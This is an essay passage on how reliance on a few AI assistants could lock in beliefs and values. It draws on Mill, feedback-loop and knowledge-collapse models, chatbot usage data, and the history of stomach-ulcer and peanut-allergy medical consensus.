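# How reliance on a few AI systems could freeze beliefs and values

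## What it means for beliefs to be locked in, and where AI answers come from

Epistemic lock-in is a state in which a society's beliefs or values stop responding to new evidence and argument, or respond much more slowly than before. The worry is old, but it has taken a new form because more than a billion people now ask AI systems questions, and a few companies run nearly all of those systems.

For well over a thousand years, nearly every astronomer in Europe and the Islamic world believed that the Sun travels round the Earth, and the tables they computed on that assumption predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. Astronomers abandoned this view after decades of dispute in letters, printed books and rival universities. Imagine if most people in 1600, including astronomers, had instead put the question to the same three or four AI systems, all built from the books then in print.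 Almost all of those books said that the Sun travels round the Earth, so the systems would probably have said so too, and the new view might have taken longer to spread.

The general term for this is AI mediation, which means people learn, write or decide using an AI system's answers instead of going directly to sources or other people.

### Stable beliefs and locked-in beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have become marginal or vanished. Its examples are geocentrism for factual beliefs, and slavery and racism for moral ones. But a belief can be dominant and persistent without being a cause for concern. The belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example, is dominant, has lasted for centuries and has no serious rival.

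A belief is locked in if it would stay the same even if the evidence changed. The belief that the Earth moves around the Sun is widely shared but not locked in. Astronomers measure the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars that this motion produces, and engineers steer spacecraft by calculations that assume it. If the shift disappeared from the measurements, or spacecraft began to miss their targets, many people would notice, and some would make their careers by publishing it. By contrast, if everyone in a village shares the only teacher's opinion and nobody can check it, they may well be right, but their belief is locked in because they would hold it whatever the facts were.

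So a true belief can be locked in, and complete agreement does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Nobody can rerun history with different evidence, so one has to look for indirect signs of lock-in, such as whether dissenters get a hearing and how long similar beliefs took to change when contrary results came in. Lock-in is also a matter of degree. A field that takes thirty years to absorb a result it could have absorbed in five is partly locked in. For moral views, which measurements rarely settle, arguments and the testimony of the people affected serve as evidence.

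Lock-in is soft when people who noticed it and tried could still undo it, though with difficulty, and hard when nobody inside the system has the power to undo it.

Current opinion, official narratives and AI developers' own values could all freeze in this way. A consensus-anchored AI, which gives the prevailing expert or majority view as its answer, could hold a whole population to what experts thought when they wrote the training text, without anyone intending it. A government or an owner with influence over the systems could deliberately fix what they output about a war or a massacre. An assistant's way of weighing privacy against safety, or candour against tact, comes largely from choices that a small staff made, and users may absorb it along with practical advice. The extreme outcome would be value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to govern the long-run future with little chance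 of later change. These cases need different remedies, because training on newer data might update an outdated consensus but would not stop a government or an owner from censoring answers.

### Mill's argument for open challenge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freezing the prevailing view can do harm even if that view is correct.

Mill began with human fallibility. Every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd, and the present age will fare no better. People still get nearer to the truth because they can correct their mistakes through experience and through discussion of what the experience means, so a judgment deserves reliance only while the means of correcting it stay within reach. Mill considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, and so may also act on it to suppress opinions they sincerely think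 harmful. He replied that it is reasonable to presume an opinion true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to, but that assuming it true in order to prevent a refutation destroys the only ground for confidence in it. Even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody could question it. The best-founded beliefs rest, in Mill's phrase, on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill presumably picked Newton as the safest case available. Physicists did question Newton's account of gravity, and in the twentieth century general relativity replaced it.

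Mill thought challenging an opinion openly matters even when it is wholly true. People who never hear an opinion contested, he argued, forget the reasons for it and eventually lose much of its meaning, until they hold it as a "dead dogma". He exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. More often, he thought, the accepted doctrine and its rival each contain part of the truth, and dissenters supply the part the majority lacks.

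Mill did not want disagreement for its own sake. He wrote that as humanity improves, the number of undisputed doctrines will keep growing, which is healthy where the doctrines are true and dangerous where they are false. But something is still lost when no one is left to argue the other side, and Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute that would press the difficulties on a learner as a real opponent would.

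Mill's targets were the law and an intolerant public. An AI assistant doesn't forbid any opinion, so his argument needs some changes before it applies here. But his remark that facts and arguments have no effect on a mind until somebody brings them before it still holds. If most people read one composed answer and stop there, an objection in a journal they never open has no effect on what they believe. However, any user can ask an assistant for the best case against its answer and have it in seconds, which comes close to the device Mill was looking for. He would probably have been only half satisfied, because he insisted that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. A summary from the same system that produced the orthodox answer doesn't meet that condition.

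### Four places where an answer takes shape

Whether users see objections depends on how developers build and run these systems. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Four things shape the text they produce.

The first source of an AI system's answers is its training text. In a stage called pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of books, web pages and other documents until it predicts them well. Millions of writers supply the words, and the developer decides what to include, filter out and weight more heavily. The collection ends at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing. This is the slowest part of the process to change, because a new collection needs a new training run. For example, Pichai told investors on 22 July that pre-training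 of Google's Gemini 4 had started (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), and the company released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Pre-training and release therefore took at least 83 days, plus any time the company spent gathering text.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of answer that human raters or other models prefer. This stage shapes the assistant's tone, what it refuses to do, and whether it tends to side with experts or lay out several views. Qiu and colleagues note that values enter the model during both pre-training and post-training. The developer has almost sole control over post-training, and can repeat it on an existing model much faster than it can train a new one.

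A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users do not normally see it. It comes from the model's developer or from an operator, a company that has built its own product on someone else's model. Changing it requires only an edit to a text file, not training, and the edit can affect every conversation from then on.

With retrieval, the system looks up current documents while it composes the answer. Control is spread more widely here. The developer decides when the system searches, a search engine ranks the results, and publishers decide what to put online and whether to let the system read it. Outsiders cannot always tell who is involved. When OpenAI launched its search feature, it said it used a mix of search technologies but did not name all its partners (Fortune, 2024). A new page can influence answers as soon as the search engine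 has indexed it.

If a large clinical trial contradicts standard medical advice, retrieval could bring it into an AI system's answers the same day. This works only if the system searches, the trial ranks well against years of older pages with the old advice, and the model gives a surprising document due weight. The developer could add a line to the system prompt the next day, but is unlikely to do so for one finding among thousands. The next round of post-training might include corrected examples. The next pre-training run would include the trial and the commentary on it, along with everything people wrote before. AI answers therefore depend heavily on retrieval to reflect a single new result.

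The parts of an AI system that a company can change fastest are also where it can do the most sudden damage. An overnight edit to a system prompt can correct or introduce an error across a billion conversations.

### How many people ask, and how few companies answer

Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in an interview on 2 November 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). That was 200 million more than two months before. Rijo reported that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. AI Mode, the part of Google Search that composes an answer instead of listing links, had passed a billion monthly users by July, according to Pichai. Many people appear in more than one of these counts, so adding them together would overstate the number of users.

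People can also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists some products with built-in models: Gmail, Chrome and Android have Gemini; Windows and Office have Microsoft's Copilot; and Facebook, Instagram and Messenger have Meta AI.

The best evidence on what people ask is an older study, from 2025, in which OpenAI and Harvard researchers analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Palazzolo and Holmes reported in *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT* that non-work queries had risen from 53% to 73% of the total in a year, and described most of them as people looking things up. Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, quotes a more modest breakdown from the research, with 24% of use as pure search and 51.6% as asking of some kind. On either reading, finding things out is a main use. By November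 2026 ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a digest of Fry's interview. That comparison understates the reach of AI answers, since Google now puts them in its own results.

It is harder to establish whether people go on from the answer to the sources. Ahrefs estimated that ChatGPT users follow links to other sites at a rate 96% lower than Google users do. Pichai said that Google's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Ahrefs and Google both have a commercial interest in their claims, and Google's AI features could send billions of clicks even if users rarely follow the links.

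Three market-research firms have estimated how use is divided among AI providers. Similarweb estimated web visits (reported in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026*, 2026), Sensor Tower estimated shares of the assistant market (reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026), and Comscore counted prompts in the United States (cited by Rijo). Claude is Anthropic's assistant.

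| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide web visits to the seven largest chatbots (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| US prompts to seven assistants (Rijo) | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | – |
| Global AI assistant market (Tech Newsday) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

Three companies account for 93% of the web visits and 84% of Sensor Tower's market. The exact shares are uncertain. Web visits leave out phone apps and the AI inside Google Search, and Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels. Sensor Tower counted 662 million monthly Gemini users in May, while Google claimed 950 million in July, a gap that two months of growth is unlikely to explain.

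ChatGPT's lead is shrinking, at least in the United States, where its share of prompts was 70% as recently as January. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) describes this shift as fragmentation. But the market is split among very few firms, and models from different firms don't necessarily give different answers.

Most people also use only a few of each firm's models. Since 9 October, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest model in the app, and Google reserves Gemini 4 Argon for paying subscribers, Rijo reported. Google does not publish how many people pay. At OpenAI, just over 100 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users do, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, or about one in twelve. If Google's proportion is similar, a single lightweight model writes the Gemini app's answers for most of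 its billion users.

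## The lock-in hypothesis: a model and a test on chatbot conversations

When one model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people, its developer will probably train the next model partly on what those people go on to write. Qiu and colleagues think this loop could lock beliefs in. A model learns what people believe from their text and their ratings of its answers, then passes those beliefs back to users, who become more confident in them. The next model then learns from those users' new text and ratings. The lock-in hypothesis holds that a population in such a loop will eventually converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

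The loop is harmful because neither side accounts for where the other's opinions come from. Users see the assistant as an independent third party, although it learned its view partly from people like them. Developers treat users' ratings as an independent source of truth, even though the assistant's earlier answers have influenced those ratings.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a hundred people have each measured the average effect of a drug once. A measurement's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, describes how informative it is. The precisions of independent measurements add up, and each measurement's weight in the combined estimate is its share of the total. If every measurement has precision 1, an AI that pools all hundred gives an answer with precision 100. Anyone who then makes one new measurement should give it a weight of 1/101.

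Each of the hundred people now reads the pooled answer and adds it to their own measurement as if the two were independent, although the pooled answer already includes that measurement. Each arrives at a precision of 101. The AI pools their beliefs again without correcting for the overlap and gets 100 × 101 = 10,100. Nobody has measured anything new, so the evidence still only justifies a precision of 100. A new measurement now gets a weight of 1/10,101, about a hundredth of what it should get. After one more round it would get about one in a million.

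Everyone in the model combines evidence by the correct formula, and their only mistake is about where the evidence came from. The pooled estimate stays the same from round to round while confidence in it grows, so nobody would notice a problem until contrary evidence arrived and failed to change the estimate.

In practice people discount what others tell them, and an AI might too. The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, who do not talk to each other. The AI counts a fraction λ₁ of the precision each person reports, and each person counts a fraction λ₂ of the precision of the AI's answer. Beliefs lock in when

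(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which precision grows on each trip round the loop. Each person weights the AI's precision by λ₂, the AI weights what comes back by λ₁, and it comes back from N − 1 people. The table applies this to the hundred people above, who each make only one measurement, with λ₁ = λ₂. The true precision of the evidence is 100 throughout.

| Trust (λ₁ = λ₂) | Growth factor | Precision of AI's answer, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
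|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.56 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 420 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,100 | 101,010,100 |

In the full model people keep measuring, so real evidence builds up steadily. Below the threshold, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. Above it, the AI's apparent precision grows exponentially, faster than the new evidence builds up. Each person's own measurements still average out to the truth, but they carry less and less weight, and the probability that anyone's overall belief settles on the true value is zero. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three growth factors. At 0.9 beliefs converged on the truth, at 1.0 they moved toward it with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

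With a hundred users, beliefs lock in if each side counts just over a tenth of the confidence the other reports. With a billion users, almost any trust would seem to be enough. A footnote in the paper cautions against this reading because people trust each voice less as the group grows: a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), population size cancels out, and beliefs lock in only when λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the answer more than its stated precision warrants. So the threat depends on whether a model that has read the same claim a million times treats it as coming from a million people or from one, which the algebra cannot settle.

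The theorem is also weaker than the word "false" suggests, because it counts any belief that differs from the truth, however slightly, as false. Above the threshold, the earliest measurements dominate the final belief, and the average of a hundred independent measurements is usually close to the truth. But people can no longer improve on that first estimate. This would do the most harm if the early evidence shared an error, for example because every textbook gave the same wrong figure, or if the truth later changed. The model includes neither case. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything AI systems learn independently of people, both of which Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in.

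### Simulated believers

In a second set of simulations, language models exchanged opinions in words. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each played a person with an opinion on a question from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views and invite others to argue against them. Another copy played an expert authority that drew its view from the group's. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the hundred copies consulted the authority and restated their opinions in under ten words, and a larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme stances.

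On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two camps with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9.

Some convergence was to be expected because all the agents consulted the same authority. They may have drifted to the extremes because their instructions said the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance. The agents were also copies of one model, so they shared its leanings. More importantly, they never received new evidence, so they had none to resist. Qiu and colleagues suggest a simulation with new evidence as a next step, which would be much closer to a test of lock-in.

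### What users wrote after GPT changed

The researchers looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a site mirroring ChatGPT. They started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over twelve months and dropped 97,809 that looked like automated traffic. They reasoned that if the loop exists, users' messages should become less varied over time, and variety should fall faster whenever OpenAI replaces a model version with one trained on newer human data.

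To measure variety, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million altogether, and arranged these in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. The main test used only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. It scored a set of messages by drawing pairs of concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both:

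D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch. Unrelated concepts meet only near the root, which gives a score close to 1, and identical concepts give 0. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that the messages kept within a branch of about a thousand.

They then looked for a kink, an abrupt change in the slope of the diversity curve, on the day the site switched versions. Most other influences on what people write change gradually and so should not produce a kink.

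On the main measure, all three switches with usable data showed a statistically significant downward kink. However, over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. For the last GPT-3.5 update, four of the six measures tested showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

The results table gives the direction and significance of the kinks but not their sizes. A separate regression on the most active 1% of users does estimate sizes, controlling for user, date, language and several other factors. On the main measure, each version update was associated with a fall of about 0.11 standard deviations, measured against the variation the controls left unexplained. That estimate is based on 181 users and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.07). Two other measures, covering 227 users each, fell by about the same amount,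 and those falls were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The changes in the remaining three were much closer to zero. If the effect is real, it is small and shows up clearly on only half the measures.

The biggest difficulty is that a new version differs from the old one in more than its exposure to newer human text. OpenAI may also have changed its style, its skill or its willingness to discuss politics. Users respond to what the model has just written, so a version with blander answers could narrow their messages straight away without having learned anything from them. A kink on the switching date would look the same whether or not the model had learned from users. Only a developer could tell these cases apart, by comparing versions that are identical except for their exposure to users' text. Qiu and colleagues urge AI companies to run randomised experiments, and suggest that outsiders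 could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people.

The researchers also consider other explanations. Users may have moved some types of tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt this explains the difference in value-laden concepts. Some people may have left for rival chatbots, but rivals did not release their models on the same dates. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. In an exploratory analysis, diversity fell with greater use among heavy users and rose among light users, possibly because people who found the model unhelpful stopped using it.

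Even if the loop caused the whole decline, that would not be lock-in, because people who write about fewer moral questions may still change their minds about them. The paper describes its results as early-stage, which seems right. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on newer models, and the models in WildChat are now several generations old.

### Faster and slower loops

Work from 2026 has instead looked at what makes such loops better or worse, including their speed. The loop in the lock-in hypothesis runs through training, but retrieval can bring a system its own earlier answers as soon as someone publishes them. It can bring users a new finding within a day, but it can bring back an old answer just as fast, as apparent confirmation. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated this loop and found that a model's responses collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. Filtering out AI-written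 pages would not fully solve the problem. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and write up its list by hand, and no detector would flag the article. Writers who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect before, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found a related result about speed. They extended the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those around them, by adding an AI that trains on the population's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates slowly enough, some way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings, but if it updates too quickly, essentially none does. They also found that several AIs, each trained on local or topic-specific data, improve learning in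 every setting, and that replacing them with a single global AI makes people worse informed about at least one thing. So a feedback loop does not always lead to false beliefs, and retraining more often does not necessarily protect against them.

It also matters whether people can find out that an answer was wrong. Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, is that copying, though easier than learning for oneself, need not leave a population better off, because copiers depend on others to do the learning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy from an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox persisted with the AI, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This is encouraging for questions where failure is obvious, such as whether a program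 runs. It is less encouraging for questions such as whether a war was just, where a wrong answer may never visibly fail.

### When people stop looking

People in the lock-in model keep making their own measurements, no matter how little weight they give them. Two other models cover the case where AI answers lead people to gather less evidence.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates people learning with the help of language models, which tend to give answers near the centre of what people have written. Learners choose between traditional research, which can turn up rare ideas, and a cheaper AI-assisted process. They consider only their own payoff, although their discoveries also benefit everyone else. Peterson represents the truth as a spread of common and rare ideas, and estimates public knowledge of it from the 100 most recent samples. With a 20% discount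 on AI-generated content, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. That figure depends on the settings chosen for the model and is not a forecast.

The Decoder reports an example from the paper in which a user asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". The answer leaves out other explanations, though it isn't fabricated. Learners can reverse this narrowing if they recognize the value of rare knowledge and seek it out. But Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse includes a decline in the value people see in looking for diverse knowledge, and someone who has only heard of monetary policy has little reason to look for another cause. People can then stop revising their beliefs even though the evidence for doing so is still available in libraries.

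*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how society produces general knowledge. A doctor needs to know both how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient, and in the model the second kind of knowledge is useless without the first. People put effort into learning mainly to solve their own problems, but in doing so they add a little to the stock of general knowledge. A programmer who fixes an unusual bug, for example, may post the solution online. Most of that benefit goes to others, so people ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. An AI that gives good advice on each person's own problem makes everyone better off at first, but people then learn less, and the stock of general knowledge shrinks as the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date.

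How far the stock of general knowledge shrinks depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, society keeps a positive stock, although better AI advice makes it smaller. If effort falls by more than 4%, the stock decays to nothing once it drops below a tipping point, and if the advice is accurate enough, it does so from any starting level. The threshold is 4 because, when general knowledge, X, is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in reward. When ε is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort as X approaches zero.

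Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This supports the idea that AI displaces public contributions, but it does not show that the elasticity exceeds 4. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also criticizes the main result for depending on this unmeasured elasticity, and it rejects the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. The case for total collapse is weakened more by that second objection than the case for decline is. In an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, as it can in formal proof and other fields where a machine can check the result, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Better personal advice still reduces it, as long as AI cannot fully replace what people contribute.

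In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. In real societies, older people pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the stability results.

Better ways of pooling and sharing what people learn always help in this model, and they raise the level of AI accuracy that society can tolerate. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, may also help by keeping effort from falling too far. More drastically, a regulator could suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then add noise to it to cap its accuracy permanently. *Cognitive Commons* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. That seems right, since users would leave a company that made its advice worse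 for one that did not.

Strictly speaking, this end state is ignorance, not lock-in. People with almost no general knowledge are very uncertain, so a single good study would change their beliefs a great deal, if anyone carried it out. In the double-counting loop, studies continue, but people are too confident to change their beliefs in response. Funding more research would help in the first case but do very little in the second, where people would first have to learn how much of their confidence came from hearing their own views repeated.

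## Stomach ulcers and peanut allergy: medical consensus that turned out wrong

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. The main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and a short course of antibiotics usually cures the infection. Researchers had considered bacteria early on, but almost all of them then stopped looking. The false belief lasted because hardly anyone gathered the evidence against it, a problem that AI systems might have made better or worse.

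### What an AI would have said in 1955, 1985 and 1995

Bacteriologists saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people. But his stain showed spiral bacteria poorly, as Freedberg and Barron had pointed out in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach biopsy. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, described them in *The Lancet* in 1983 and later argued that the bacteria caused ulcers. Most specialists doubted it. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the infection. That was about ten years after the first reports, too soon for most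 of the doubters to have retired. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

A consensus-anchored AI would probably have answered along these lines:

| Year | To a patient | To a doctor | To a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Acid and stress cause ulcers. Take antacids, eat bland food and rest. | Reduce the acid, in severe cases by surgery. | A large study found no bacteria in the stomach. Work on acid or stress. |
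| 1985 | Take an acid-suppressing drug, perhaps for years, because ulcers often return. | Prescribe the same drug. Antibiotics are not an accepted treatment. | Two Australians report a link with a bacterium, but most specialists are unconvinced. |
| 1995 | Ask for a test for *H. pylori*. Antibiotics may cure you. | Test for the infection and treat it. | The main cause is known. Study drug resistance, and why most infected people never get an ulcer. |

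In 1955 and 1985, a good doctor would have told the patient much the same as the AI, so the AI would have added no error of its own. The researcher had more to lose from a wrong answer. But the AI could also have helped, because its training data would have included Freedberg and Barron's paper. If a researcher in 1955 had asked whether Palmer's stain could have missed spiral bacteria, the AI might have given the right answer, though it would have given the wrong one to someone who asked only whether bacteria cause ulcers.

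### The odds on a challenge to consensus

Suppose 1 in 50 challenges to a medical consensus is right, so the odds that any one challenge is right are 1 to 49. A study then finds a result that is five times as likely if the challenge is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 5 to 49, a probability of 5/54, or about 9%. An AI that sides with the consensus at this point will be right about 91% of the time.

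A second independent study of the same strength would raise the probability to 34%, and a third to 72%, so somebody has to run both while the challenge still looks wrong. If a study would settle the matter, a 9% chance of success justifies running it whenever success is worth more than about eleven times the study's cost, and a cure for a common chronic disease is worth far more than that.

At 9%, most patients should follow the consensus, but this depends on the downsides of the alternative. Someone facing stomach surgery might sensibly try two weeks of antibiotics first. An AI that states the consensus without the 9% leaves out a number the patient needs to make that decision.

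The 1 in 50 figure is only an illustration. If 1 challenge in 1,000 is right, the same study raises the probability that the challenger is right to 0.5%, and an AI that encouraged every challenger would waste a lot of money and harm some patients.

The main danger is that one AI gives every researcher the same advice. Say 200 researchers work on a disease, and each has an independent 1% chance of pursuing an unpopular idea out of stubbornness or curiosity. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If they all ask the same assistant and it talks them all out of it, the chance is zero, although each was given reasonable advice.

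### Zollman's model, and when it applies

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors who choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and each doctor starts with a random degree of belief about which. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they think is better to 1,000 patients. They then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula used in the odds above.

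In Zollman's simulations, the new drug works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. But about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients given the new drug will still show fewer than 500 successes. Doctors learn nothing about the new drug by prescribing the old one, so if they all come to prefer the old drug, they get no further evidence that could correct them and stay wrong permanently.

When every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can turn the whole group against the new drug at once. If each doctor instead hears from only two neighbours in a ring, some keep prescribing it, and their later results may persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that thinly connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. Strong initial opinions had a similar benefit because they also kept both drugs in use for a while. Zollman called this transient diversity.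 The diversity has to be temporary, because when he combined strong opinions with thin connections, the doctors never agreed.

Getting information through AI looks like the fully connected case, since an assistant that has read everything can tell everyone about every result. It may even be worse, because the doctors in the model exchange data and draw their own conclusions, while someone who asks an AI often gets only the conclusion.

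Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that having fewer connections helps only on hard problems. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1% success rate, fully connected groups chose the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for fully connected groups.

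Medical research involves thousands of people, and antibiotics make a large difference to ulcers. If the model is any guide, an AI that spread results quickly would have done little harm in the ulcer case and might have saved years. However, Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed, meaning that somebody has to keep testing the less popular option for a while. They suggest relying on stubborn or exploratory researchers, and on higher standards for how much data settles a question, instead of restricting communication.

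They also examined a variant, by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which people sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better than full connection when people did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. By analogy, an AI that shares everything would help a field whose members keep exploring and could hurt one whose members all act on the AI's best guess. Nobody knows which real fields resemble which version of the model, and Rosenstock and colleagues call the match between model and world "loose at best".

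### Had the idea died before 1954?

Zollman used Palmer's study as his example of a misleading result that spread too fast. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann dispute that history in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021). They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language work on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the letters "acid". Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail.

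A wider search gives a rough check on Palmer's influence. In PubMed, 10 of the 2,579 ulcer papers from 1943 to 1953 matched a word beginning with "bacter", as did 13 of the 3,251 from the next eleven years. Both shares are 0.4%, and most of the first ten papers were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, the share should have fallen, but it was already close to zero.

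Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons why interest in a bacterial cause had faded. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. From 1943 surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this seemed to work. A surge in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War made stress a plausible cause, and some doctors believed in an "ulcer personality". Many thought ulcers had several causes at once, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

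Their search left out work in other languages and 21 papers they could not obtain, and automatic indexing may have missed others. They also had too little citation data to measure directly how many people relied on Palmer. But anyone who says that one study did the damage now seems to bear the burden of proof.

A consensus-anchored AI in 1950 would therefore probably not have mentioned bacteria. Asked what causes ulcers, it would have listed acid, stress and perhaps heredity, much as the model in Peterson's example answered "monetary policy" when asked about inflation. An omission like this is harder to correct than a mistaken study such as Palmer's, because researchers who never hear of bacteria have no result whose methods they can question.

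The bacterial explanation was still worth investigating in the 1950s. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that it had promising lines of inquiry and that its supporters could have answered each of the main objections with the knowledge of the time.

Radomski and colleagues also say that other historical examples of the effect in Zollman's model may be hard to find. They doubt that wide sharing would have misled everyone, because the more people read a flawed study, the more likely someone is to spot the flaw. AI summaries could weaken this safeguard. If most people read only a two-sentence summary of Palmer's paper, few of them will see which stain he used.

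### Peanuts: when the consensus changes but the text doesn't

Researchers kept testing the medical advice on peanuts, and it changed fairly quickly. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to keep peanuts from them until the age of three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In the LEAP trial, published in 2015, researchers assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it. By the age of five, about 17% of those told to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with about 3% of those told to eat it. The old advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. In 2017, US guidelines recommended introducing peanut early, from four to six months for the infants at highest risk, usually after an allergy test.

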